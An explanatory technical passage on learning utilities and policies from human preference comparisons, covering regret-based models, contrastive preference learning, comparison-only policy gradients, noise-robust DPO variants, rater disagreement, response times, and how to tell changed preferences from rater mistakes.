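Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips sum to −2, but the regret of the first is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split if the rater judges by sums, but predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first clip if the rater judges by regret.

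To test this on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van delivers goods on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and roads carry small penalties. They taught the rules to paid online participants, let them play, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

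The regret model predicted people's answers better than the sum model, but neither predicted them well. On held-out answers, the regret model typically gave the actual answer a 57% chance, the sum model 54% and guessing 50% (average logistic losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). When the researchers learned utilities from small parts of the data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large parts, both models led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the sum model, which performed worse than random driving without those data.

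Participants knew the true scoring rules and had played the game, so they could tell roughly where a clip was heading. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what the best policy would have done, so regret could describe their judgement less well.

Calculating regret requires the best policy for each candidate utility, which is slow. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the calculation with a trick similar to DPO's. If the agent also receives a small bonus for random behaviour, weighted by α, the regret of an action under the best policy is −α times the logarithm of its probability. The regret of a clip is the sum of these. Ignoring any discount for later steps, the loss is

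−log σ(α Σ log π(actions in the preferred clip) − α Σ log π(actions in the other clip)).

Suppose α is 1 and the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 to the three actions in the preferred clip, which multiply to 0.2. The other clip's actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.05. The policy then gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80%. Training this way needs no separate utility and no reinforcement learning. Unlike the original DPO derivation, the method applies to behaviour with many steps.

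With unlimited answers from a rater who follows the regret model, the method recovers the best policy. With stored data, it has the same weakness as DPO. Halving each clip's product of action probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the policy can move probability to actions missing from the data. To prevent this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's log-probabilities by a number λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, halving both products lowers the probability of the recorded answer from 47% to 39%, so training favours recorded actions. They also train the policy to imitate the data first.

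On six simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, contrastive preference learning matched methods based on reinforcement learning, trained 1.6 times faster and used a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it outperformed them on five of the six tasks. However, the labels came from a trained agent that judged by regret, exactly as the method assumes.

### Moving the policy with comparisons alone

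A developer who distrusts every model of the utility can use comparisons simply to test small changes to the policy. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, propose a method, ZPG, with four steps:

1. Pick a random direction v and make a second policy by moving the parameters a distance μ along it.
2. Run both policies to get N pairs of trajectories, and ask M raters about each pair.
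3. Convert the share of raters who prefer the second policy's trajectory into a difference in utility, and average over the pairs.
4. Move the parameters along v in proportion to this difference, or against v if it is negative.

The conversion requires a known link function, the formula that turns a difference in utility into a probability of preference. If 73% of raters prefer the changed policy's trajectory, the Bradley–Terry model implies a gain of about 1. But if the probability rises linearly, by 10 percentage points per unit of utility, the gain is 2.3. ZPG would then move in the right direction but by the wrong amount if it assumed the Bradley–Terry model.

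*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) therefore uses only the direction. Each rater compares a batch of D trajectories from one policy with a batch from the other, and the majority vote over N comparisons determines whether to move along v or against it. The link function can be unknown, as long as it is smooth and symmetric and the chance of preferring a batch rises with its average utility.

Comparing batches of trajectories matters when results vary. Suppose the current policy always earns a utility of 1, while the changed one earns 0 in 70% of attempts and 5 in the rest. The changed policy has the higher average utility, 1.5. But when comparing single trajectories, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer it only 48% of the time, and error-free raters prefer it only 30% of the time. Zhang and Ying (2025) note in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown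 Link Function* that the policy with the highest average utility can differ from the one people prefer most often. Larger batches bring the vote closer to a comparison of averages, although Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not judge large batches accurately.

Both methods come with proofs that they approach a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters would noticeably alter the average utility. This might be only a local optimum. The proofs assume that average utility varies smoothly with the parameters. For ZPG, the number of answers needed to bring the squared slope below ε is at most of the order of

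d⁸H³/ε⁵ × log(d/ε),

where d is the number of policy parameters and H the number of steps in a trajectory. Doubling d multiplies this by about 256. For Sign-SZPO, the bound on the slope, leaving out logarithmic factors, is of the order of

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√s × N^(1/4)) + √ε_D],

where T is the number of updates and s is how steeply the probability of preference rises around zero. ε_D is the smallest difference in average utility that the vote can reliably detect, and shrinks at least as fast as H/√D. Halving all three terms through these bounds takes 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many votes per update and batches 16 times as large. The raters then have to watch about 1,000 times as many trajectories. ZPG's bound grows by about the same factor if the slope is to halve.

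These are worst-case limits, but some growth with d is unavoidable. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) proves that even when every comparison is correct, estimating the best direction to an accuracy of ε takes at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) comparisons. Moving in a random direction avoids this estimation but makes slower progress. With 100 parameters, only about 8% of a random step's length lies along the best direction on average. The cup's utility has two weights, whereas a neural network policy usually has thousands of parameters.

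In ZPG's own experiment, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid in which 40% of its moves went the opposite way. ZPG earned an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for the usual method, PPO with a learned reward model, and 1.71 for online DPO. Standard DPO earned −4.13, partly because its derivation assumes predictable moves and partly because it stayed close to a poor reference policy. But every algorithm collected 1,000 pairs of trajectories between policy updates, and 1,000 simulated raters judged each pair, so ZPG's gain of 0.14 over PPO took a million answers per update.

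The Sign-SZPO experiments went to the other extreme, with a single answer per update. Two simulated robots started from policies that imitated expert data. The simulated rater used either a logistic link, which the other methods assume, or a linear one. These are the average final returns:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
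| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the linear link, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG lost about 390 and 250. Single trajectories were enough here because the robots' movements are almost entirely predictable, so one trajectory represents its policy well.

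The reward model's policy ended up worse than it started, although its learned reward kept rising. This is over-optimisation again, but it may not be typical, since Christiano and colleagues had much more success with learned utilities on simulated robots. A better test would use human raters and give each method the same number of answers and the best-known way of using them.

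## Learning from judgements that contain mistakes

Raters get tired, misread answers and press the wrong button, so some recorded preferences contradict what the rater wanted at the time. Such preferences are called label noise, and the direct update treats them like any other preference.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the cup robot has the weights (1, 1.5), with which it chooses correctly in Tasks 1 and 2. In Task 1 it shows C = (0, 3), the best motion. The owner isn't paying attention and answers that A = (3, 0) is better, although A has a true utility of 3 and C has 6. The direct update adds (3, −3), so the weights become (4, −1.5). A now scores 12, B 1 and C −4.5, so the robot shows A, the worst motion, the next time Task 1 comes up.

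If the owner then returns C, the update exactly undoes the mistake and the weights go back to (1, 1.5), so the mistake causes one bad round. But if the owner instead returns B, which is also better than A, the weights become (2, 0.5) and the robot shows A again. Returning B a second time changes the weights to (0, 2.5), which fixes Task 1 but makes the robot choose wrongly in Task 2.

Mistakes increase the slack term in the regret bound for the direct update. Replacing C with A lowers the true utility by 3, so that round has a slack of 3. If the owner makes this mistake once every 60 rounds and otherwise gives good feedback, the average slack is 0.05. With α = 0.5, this adds 0.1 to the bound, however long the robot trains. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johanssson, 2025) reports a similar limit for a method that adjusts a controller using only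 comparisons. Its bound contains noise terms that more rounds don't remove, although the controller still came close to the optimum in simulations.

Switching to the logistic loss doesn't prevent the damage. The model gives "A over C" a probability of 18%, so the multiplier is 0.82. The weights become (3.45, −0.95), which also select A. Mistaken answers are often ones the model considers unlikely, and the logistic loss produces its largest steps for those answers.

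A smaller step helps. If the logistic step is a tenth of the size, the weights become about (1.245, 1.255) and C stays narrowly ahead, scoring 3.764 to B's 3.755 and A's 3.736. A direct update a tenth of the size would still have switched the robot's choice to A. But small steps also make the robot slower to learn from correct answers, and they help here only because it had already learned its weights with larger steps.

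### Where to expect mistakes

A learner can discount mistakes better if it knows when they are likely. The simplest noise model reverses every answer with the same probability, which suits a rater who sometimes presses the wrong button. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors become more common as the utility gap shrinks. Gaussian noise has a similar effect but makes large errors rarer. The ridge model, which Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Programming by Feedback*, allows errors only when the gap is below a threshold. The table shows how often a rater would answer correctly under each model:

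| Noise model | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1.5 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate everywhere (10%) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bradley–Terry | 52% | 62% | 82% | 95% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 54% | 69% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Ridge, threshold 1 | 55% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The true gap between A and C is 3. The owner would make that mistake about 5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, but never under this ridge model.

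With the direct update, a mistake on a close call can cause a large loss on another task, even though little utility is at stake in the call itself. In Task 3, the rater should slightly prefer G = (0, 2), with utility 4, to F = (1.8, 1), with utility 3.8. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a wrong answer 45% of the time. Suppose the robot has the weights (1.6, 3.5), which are right on all three tasks, and the rater wrongly returns F. The weights become (3.4, 2.5), and the robot now shows A in Task 1, so a mistake of 0.2 in utility leads to a loss of 3. A full logistic step would have given weights of about (2.77, 2.85), and the robot would still show C.

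*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests how errors affect a language model training method that also learns which of two preferences is stronger. When the researchers reversed these strength judgements uniformly at random, win rates fell as the error rate rose. The errors did less harm when they were concentrated on close calls.

People also answer carelessly for reasons other than a small gap. *Interactive Robot Education*, from the group behind *Programming by Feedback*, mentions raters who lose interest because every behaviour they see is equally unsatisfactory. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points to long or hard-to-read answers, which take more effort to judge.

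In 2021 the B-Pref benchmark combined several of these errors in one simulated teacher. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray describe it as the field's first benchmark in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The teacher compares clips by their true reward with Bradley–Terry noise, can give more weight to the end of a clip, skips pairs where the behaviour is too poor, and reverses some answers at random. The benchmark tested Christiano and colleagues' method and a successor designed to need less feedback. Both worked well only when the teacher made no errors, and their performance dropped significantly as its answers became more random.

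Language models can also be sensitive to mistaken judgements. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which reversing an additional 10% of preferences could lower a model's win rate by 30 percentage points.

### A rater whose error level is unknown

In *Programming by Feedback*, the robot shows one new trajectory at a time, and the rater says whether it is better than the best one so far. Like the Bayesian fit described earlier, the robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which it updates using the ridge model. If z is the first option's utility minus the second's and δ is the threshold, the model assumes that the rater is always right when |z| is above δ. When |z| is below δ, the rater prefers the first option with probability (δ + z)/(2δ).

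Since the robot doesn't know δ, Akrour and colleagues assume that each answer has its own threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. The robot then needs the average probability over all these thresholds. For a positive gap z below M:

1. Thresholds from 0 to z give a correct answer every time. They contribute z to the integral over δ.
2. Thresholds from z to M give a correct answer with probability 1/2 + z/2δ. Integrating this from z to M gives (M − z)/2 + (z/2) × ln(M/z).
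3. Adding the two parts and dividing by M gives the average.

The result, which also holds for negative gaps, is

P(rater prefers the first option) = 1/2 + (z/2M) × (1 + ln(M/|z|)).

With M = 1, the rater is right about 67% of the time at a gap of 0.1 and 92% at a gap of 0.5. Both figures are higher than for a fixed threshold of 1 because most thresholds in the range are lower.

If M is too small, one mistake can permanently rule out the true weights. Akrour and colleagues scale the weights to length 1, which makes the true gap between A and C about 1.34. With M = 1, the owner's slip is impossible under the true weights, so their probability would fall to zero and later answers could not raise it. With M = 2, the slip has a probability of 3%, so later answers can raise the probability of the true weights again.

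Akrour and colleagues considered a single fixed threshold for each rater, but one unusually large mistake could then prevent the robot from identifying an otherwise consistent utility function. They let the threshold vary instead, partly to allow for raters who change their minds and for several people training the same robot. This approach is more cautious and may slow learning.

But a varying threshold only makes the robot tolerate contradictions. The distribution over the weights is a product with one factor for each answer, so the order of the answers makes no difference. If the owner's taste reverses after 50 answers, those 50 still count as much as the new ones that contradict them.

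In simulation, the method needed an average of two comparisons to learn to balance a pole on a cart, compared with about 15 for an earlier method. It needed about 15 to balance a bicycle and 30 to learn the target behaviour in a grid with 25 cells. Akrour and colleagues also trained Nao, a humanoid robot, on simple tasks such as raising a hand. This took 10 comparisons when they described the robot's position with 13 possible states, and 24 with 20 states.

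The grid experiment also varied how error-prone the simulated rater was and how error-prone the robot assumed the rater to be. The rater's actual reliability mattered most for performance. More surprisingly, raters made more mistakes when the robot assumed they were less reliable. Under that assumption, the robot learns little from each answer, so it keeps showing poor trajectories, which are harder to tell apart. When the robot treats a competent rater as reliable, it soon shows better trajectories, and the error rate falls.

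The experiment only included robots whose assumed error level was accurate or too high, so it doesn't show that trusting the rater is safer. A robot that trusts the rater too much could rule out the true weights after one mistake by the rater.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If every answer has the same probability ε of being reversed, a developer can change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) did this for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*, and the same correction works for a separate utility function. They derive it from the log-odds of each answer, but it also follows from two equations.

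Let L(C over A) be the ordinary logistic loss for the answer "C over A", and L̂ the corrected loss. If the rater really prefers C, the record contains "C over A" with probability 1 − ε and "A over C" with probability ε. The corrected loss should equal the ordinary loss on average, whichever motion the rater prefers:

(1 − ε) × L̂(C over A) + ε × L̂(A over C) = L(C over A)

(1 − ε) × L̂(A over C) + ε × L̂(C over A) = L(A over C)

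Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms with L̂(A over C) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so

L̂(C over A) = [(1 − ε) × L(C over A) − ε × L(A over C)] / (1 − 2ε).

The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the multiplier of every gradient step. An older method, conservative DPO, subtracts ε instead, which makes the model less confident in every answer. A third method puts the flip rate into the likelihood, so the loss becomes −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], where p is the probability the model gives the recorded answer.

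The table applies all four losses to the choice between A and C, starting from the weights (1, 1.5) and assuming an error rate of 10%. The last column is the average step towards C if the rater always prefers C and one answer in ten is reversed:

| Loss | Step towards C after "C over A" | Step towards A after "A over C" | Average step towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
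| Conservative | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Flip rate in the likelihood | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

On average, training with the noise-corrected loss takes the same step as training with the ordinary loss would on error-free answers, but it takes its largest steps after mistakes. The method doesn't identify wrong answers, so it needs enough right ones to outweigh them, which takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that, with an error rate of ε, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers as DPO needs without errors. This multiple is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%, and at 50% the answers contain no information.

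When training repeats stored answers, the correction can also make the utility gaps keep growing, as they do with the linear loss. This happens if the record contains each question only once and the model can fit all the answers, because the multiplier never falls below a fixed minimum (0.125 when ε = 0.1), however well the weights fit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this growth in their proofs by limiting the size of the parameters.

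The researchers tested the method on a language model that had to continue film reviews positively. Another model scored the results from 0 to 1. After the researchers reversed 40% of the 10,000 training preferences, DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Noise-corrected DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on the original preferences. The test favoured the method because the researchers had removed the close calls and chosen which preferences to reverse at random, as the method assumes.

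### Estimating which answers are wrong

Developers rarely know the error rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. A single rate also applies equally to careful and careless answers. Several newer methods try to identify suspicious answers. *PORT* (2026) groups noise-robust versions of DPO by whether they soften the labels, filter out suspicious pairs or change how much each pair counts.

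Xu and colleagues put the flip rate into the likelihood but estimate a separate one for each pair. A small logistic model predicts it from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the policy's implied utilities are. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the training step reverses direction. If the estimate for "A over C" were 70%, the cup robot would take a small step of about 0.1 towards C.

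They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by an AI model. Reversing 40% of the preferences lowered DPO's accuracy at ranking test pairs from 68% to 52%. The accuracy of their own method fell only from 73% to 71%, while that of noise-corrected DPO fell to 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

But in this experiment, whether a preference was reversed depended on features of the text, so there was a pattern to find. Xu and colleagues made it harder to find by letting their method use only the length features, but people's mistakes may still be less predictable. The practical damage was also smaller than the drop in ranking accuracy suggests. With 40% of preferences reversed, DPO's answers still beat the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 67% with none reversed.

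Every method of this kind has to assume that most answers are correct, and the data can't confirm this. A model with all the preferences reversed would fit the same answers equally well if it also treated the rater as wrong wherever the original model treated the rater as right.

Even a learner that knows the true utility function can't identify every mistake. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model and whose answers are then reversed half the time. The best possible guess about whether a given answer was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|), where the gap is the difference in utility between the two options. This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. To find every reversal among 10,000 answers, the gaps would have to be about 9 or more.

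The paper's own method, RW-DPO, gives each answer a reliability between 0 and 1. Every reliability starts at 1, and a penalty keeps it there unless the model clearly contradicts the answer. An answer has no effect at 0.5 and counts as its opposite at 0. The method alternates between updating the reliabilities and training the policy.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties. It compares each judgement with the policy's current preference between the two options, then splits the judgement's weight between three possibilities: the judgement is right, it is reversed, or the options are about equally good. It trains on a mixture of the corresponding losses. Early in training, when the policy's preferences are still unreliable, it uses ordinary DPO.

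Luo and colleagues compared these methods on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reversed up to 30% of about 20,000 UltraFeedback preferences at random. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each method's answers to those of DPO trained on the original preferences:

| Method | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
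| Conservative DPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise-corrected DPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two newer methods outperformed the older ones, even though only the older ones were given the error rate. However, they may not have succeeded by finding the mistakes. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the reversed preferences, but also 11–13% of the others, and at most half of the preferences it flagged had been reversed. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed preferences no more often than random corrections would have, yet it performed just as well. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had not reversed any preferences. Part of the benefit might come from errors already in UltraFeedback, or from some general effect of training less strictly on every label.

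Cho and colleagues' own results are more encouraging about detecting reversed preferences. When 20% of preferences were reversed, their method gave the reversed preference a higher "reversed" weight in 73% of random pairings with an unreversed one. When they removed the option of reversing answers, the average win rate fell from 59% to 52%. Their settings differed from the other study's, and their win rates came from a single training run, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

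Both methods judge the rater's answers against what the model has learned so far, which could reinforce the model's own early errors. If the cup robot had wrongly learned the weights (4, −1.5), it would treat the owner's correction "C over A" as very likely a mistake. Cho and colleagues found no sign of self-reinforcing errors in their experiments, but acknowledge that their method may fail when the policy and the reference policy share systematic errors.

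### When raters disagree

Random reversals are easier to handle than human disagreement because more answers can outweigh the reversals, as Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds show. But when two people want different things, neither is mistaken, and collecting more answers from both won't make them agree. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in human preferences, because people differ, behave inconsistently and judge the same pair differently at different times.

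Cho and colleagues checked their method against MultiPref, a dataset that records where people disagreed. The average weight on "about equally good" was 8.1% for pairs where people were unanimous, 9.0% where they were divided and 10.0% where most called it a tie. This is the expected order, but the differences are too small to reliably identify individual disputed pairs.

Pooling answers from different people can hide how strongly a minority feels. Suppose three people share the cup robot. One prefers the wide motion to the direct one by 4 units of utility, and the other two prefer the direct motion by 1.5 each. On average, the wide motion is better by 0.33. If all three follow the Bradley–Terry model and answer equally often, the wide motion wins only 45% of comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers would estimate that the direct motion is better by 0.2, however many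 answers there were.

### Response time

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long each answer takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold b in favour of one option. The evidence accumulates at an average rate v, the difference in utility between the two options, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Ignoring the response times gives the Bradley–Terry model again, with a choice probability of σ(2bv).

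If one person answers the same question many times, and we count the answers as +1 and −1, then

v = b × (average answer) / (average response time).

In the example, with b = 0.5, the person who strongly prefers the wide motion takes a little over half as long to answer as the other two. But applying this formula to all three together gives −0.28, which still favours the direct motion. Echenique and colleagues therefore weight each answer according to its own response time, with very fast answers counting most. They prove that the average of these weighted answers approaches the average utility gap, even if the data are anonymous and each person answers only once. They also estimate the threshold from the response times.

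The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The aim was to recover the group's average preference from anonymous samples. With 5,000 answers, the angle between the estimated and target weights was about 4°, compared with about 6° or 7° for a Bradley–Terry model that ignored response time. The improvement is real but small, and the target was itself an average of Bradley–Terry estimates for each person.

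*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of rater from a few choices alone, and that adding response times makes adaptation possible. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time and agreement between raters as signs of how strong a preference is, which is hard to infer when each comparison appears only once.

Response time can't show whether a particular answer is wrong. A slow answer suggests that the person values the options about equally, which makes a mistake more likely. But in the basic drift-diffusion model, for a given utility gap and threshold, wrong answers take as long on average as right ones. Using response times can even make a careless click more harmful. If the cup's owner hits "A" by accident after half a second, the method treats this as a strong preference for A.

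The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A cautious person who thinks longer will seem to care less, and so will a slow reader, unless the model allows for reading time. Reading time could be a serious problem for language models, whose answers vary greatly in length. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would take almost no effort.

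## Telling a changed preference from a mistake

If the cup's owner answers in Task 1 that A = (3, 0) is better than C = (0, 3), the answer could be a slip, as in the earlier example. But the owner may have bought a lid for the cup, so that spills matter less. If the true weights have changed from (1, 2) to (2, 1), A is now the best motion, with a utility of 6 against 4 for B and 3 for C. The robot records the same answer in both cases, but it should give that answer little weight if it was a slip and trust it over the old ones if the owner's preferences have changed.

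It takes several answers to tell a changed preference from a mistake. With the lid on, the owner would keep choosing A over C, and would still prefer D to E in Task 2 (8 against 2.5). A careless owner would occasionally contradict earlier answers in both tasks, but usually return to the old answer when asked again.

### What can change

A rater's answers can shift for several reasons besides a new goal, and each tends to leave a different trace:

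| What changes | Example | Trace in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's goal | The owner buys a lid | Lasting reversals in one direction, only where uprightness matters |
| Understanding of the task | The owner notices that jerky motions make the coffee slosh | Early reversals on a few distinctions, then steadier answers |
| Attention | The owner is tired | Reversals in both directions, even within a session, mostly on close calls |
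| Use of the scale | The owner now gives a 3 to motions that used to get a 4 | Scores move together while the ranking stays much the same |
| Who the raters are | A flatmate takes over | A jump on the day the new person starts |

People's understanding often changes when they judge something unfamiliar. In *Who Validates the Validators* (2024), people needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but worked out those criteria only by grading. They added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted old criteria to fit the model's usual behavior. The paper calls this criteria drift. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users both revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and became more likely to mention formatting and readability.

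Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people each label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 30 dialogues, then in about 175 others, then in the same 30 again. On average, people kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique. The total number of labels hardly changed, but "liking" became 25% less common and "labeling" 46% more common, and the most frequent change was from "liking" to "labeling". Random mistakes would occur in both directions and leave the count for each label about the same.

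Language models that learned from the later labels also did slightly better. But the test labels came from the middle of the study, after a session in which the researchers had answered questions about the task, so the later labels may simply follow the same conventions as the test labels.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated more closely with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores, so they may have arrived at a shared understanding. But on some of these texts, their first scores had differed by more than 50 points, and at least one of the two was probably an error. Correcting such errors would produce part of the pattern even if neither annotator's preferences had changed.

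Changes in how people use a scale are easier to see when everyone rates the same thing twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one unchanged idea in both. That idea's average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, though this could be due to chance. The importance the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria stayed stable.

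Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an idea-selection system to the first set of ratings. The system's apparent gains disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That correction is noisy, because one person's score for one idea has to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeds random variation. Examiners who mark essays can also become stricter or more lenient, and *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* presents a statistical model of this.

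Comparisons avoid most of this problem, because a stricter owner lowers both scores and the better motion still scores higher. But strictness also affects the direct update, since a stricter owner will correct motions they would once have accepted.

A change of annotators can look like a change of opinion. When a new annotator joined the third round of labelling in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39%. The new annotator marked 67% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30% and 25% for the two returning annotators. Recording who gave each answer makes it easy to check whether the annotators changed or their opinions did.

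### Fatigue and the order of questions

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. The students also became faster, but most of the speed-up came well before the sharpest drop in agreement.

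Timing was the best predictor of agreement, which was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. This is hard to interpret, because the gaps were longest in the later batches, when the students may also have been most tired. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side. The study can't separate carelessness from shifting standards, because it compares the students with each other, not with their own earlier answers.

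Evidence on fatigue in other kinds of work is mixed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* cites research in which nurses made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no sign of fatigue in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service. They criticise most earlier evidence because it relies on patterns in existing records and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance. A developer should therefore check whether late answers are worse before discarding them.

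What raters have just seen can also shift their judgement. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether coloured dots were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to count more of the ambiguous ones as blue. Similarly, as the robot improves and spills become rare, the cup's owner may start to see a slight tilt as a bad mistake.

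But this effect isn't reliable. It reverses when people learn after each answer whether they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who had seen few diseased skin images and received feedback stayed more reluctant to report disease in the next block. Even without feedback, people looking for abnormal blood cells showed little or no shift in a study by Lyu and colleagues.

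Even the layout of a questionnaire can affect people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites research in which annotators marked 40% of tweets as offensive when they judged offensive language and hate speech on one screen, but 34% with one particular order of the two questions. Keeping the layout fixed and randomising the order of the items prevents such effects from being mistaken for preference drift.

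### The kidney-allocation study

In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results describe the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

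On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly split. People who considered more features were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues see these associations as evidence that the instability isn't just random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more mistakes on close calls, even if preferences never change. The 6–20% figure pools repeated questions within and between sessions, so it combines slips with changes of mind.

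The researchers looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Predictions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12) and unlikely to be due to chance. Sixty answers don't determine eight weights precisely, so two models' predictions would differ somewhat even for a person who never changed. But that imprecision alone wouldn't make agreement fall as the time between sessions grows.

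Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both kinds of stability:

| Repeated answers | Models | People | Apparent mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, but from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little change |
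| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed the importance of features, or answered more randomly |

These mechanisms are interpretations. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers report that "model shift" rose strongly over time for people who were unstable on both measures, but it adds up all the changes so far, so it can never fall. These people also answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which could mean they were careless.

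Unstable people were harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. For people unstable on both measures, networks trained on one session also made more errors as time passed, and the rise was clear for three of the four training sessions. Constant random noise would make people hard to predict but wouldn't cause this rise. Changing preferences or declining attention could.

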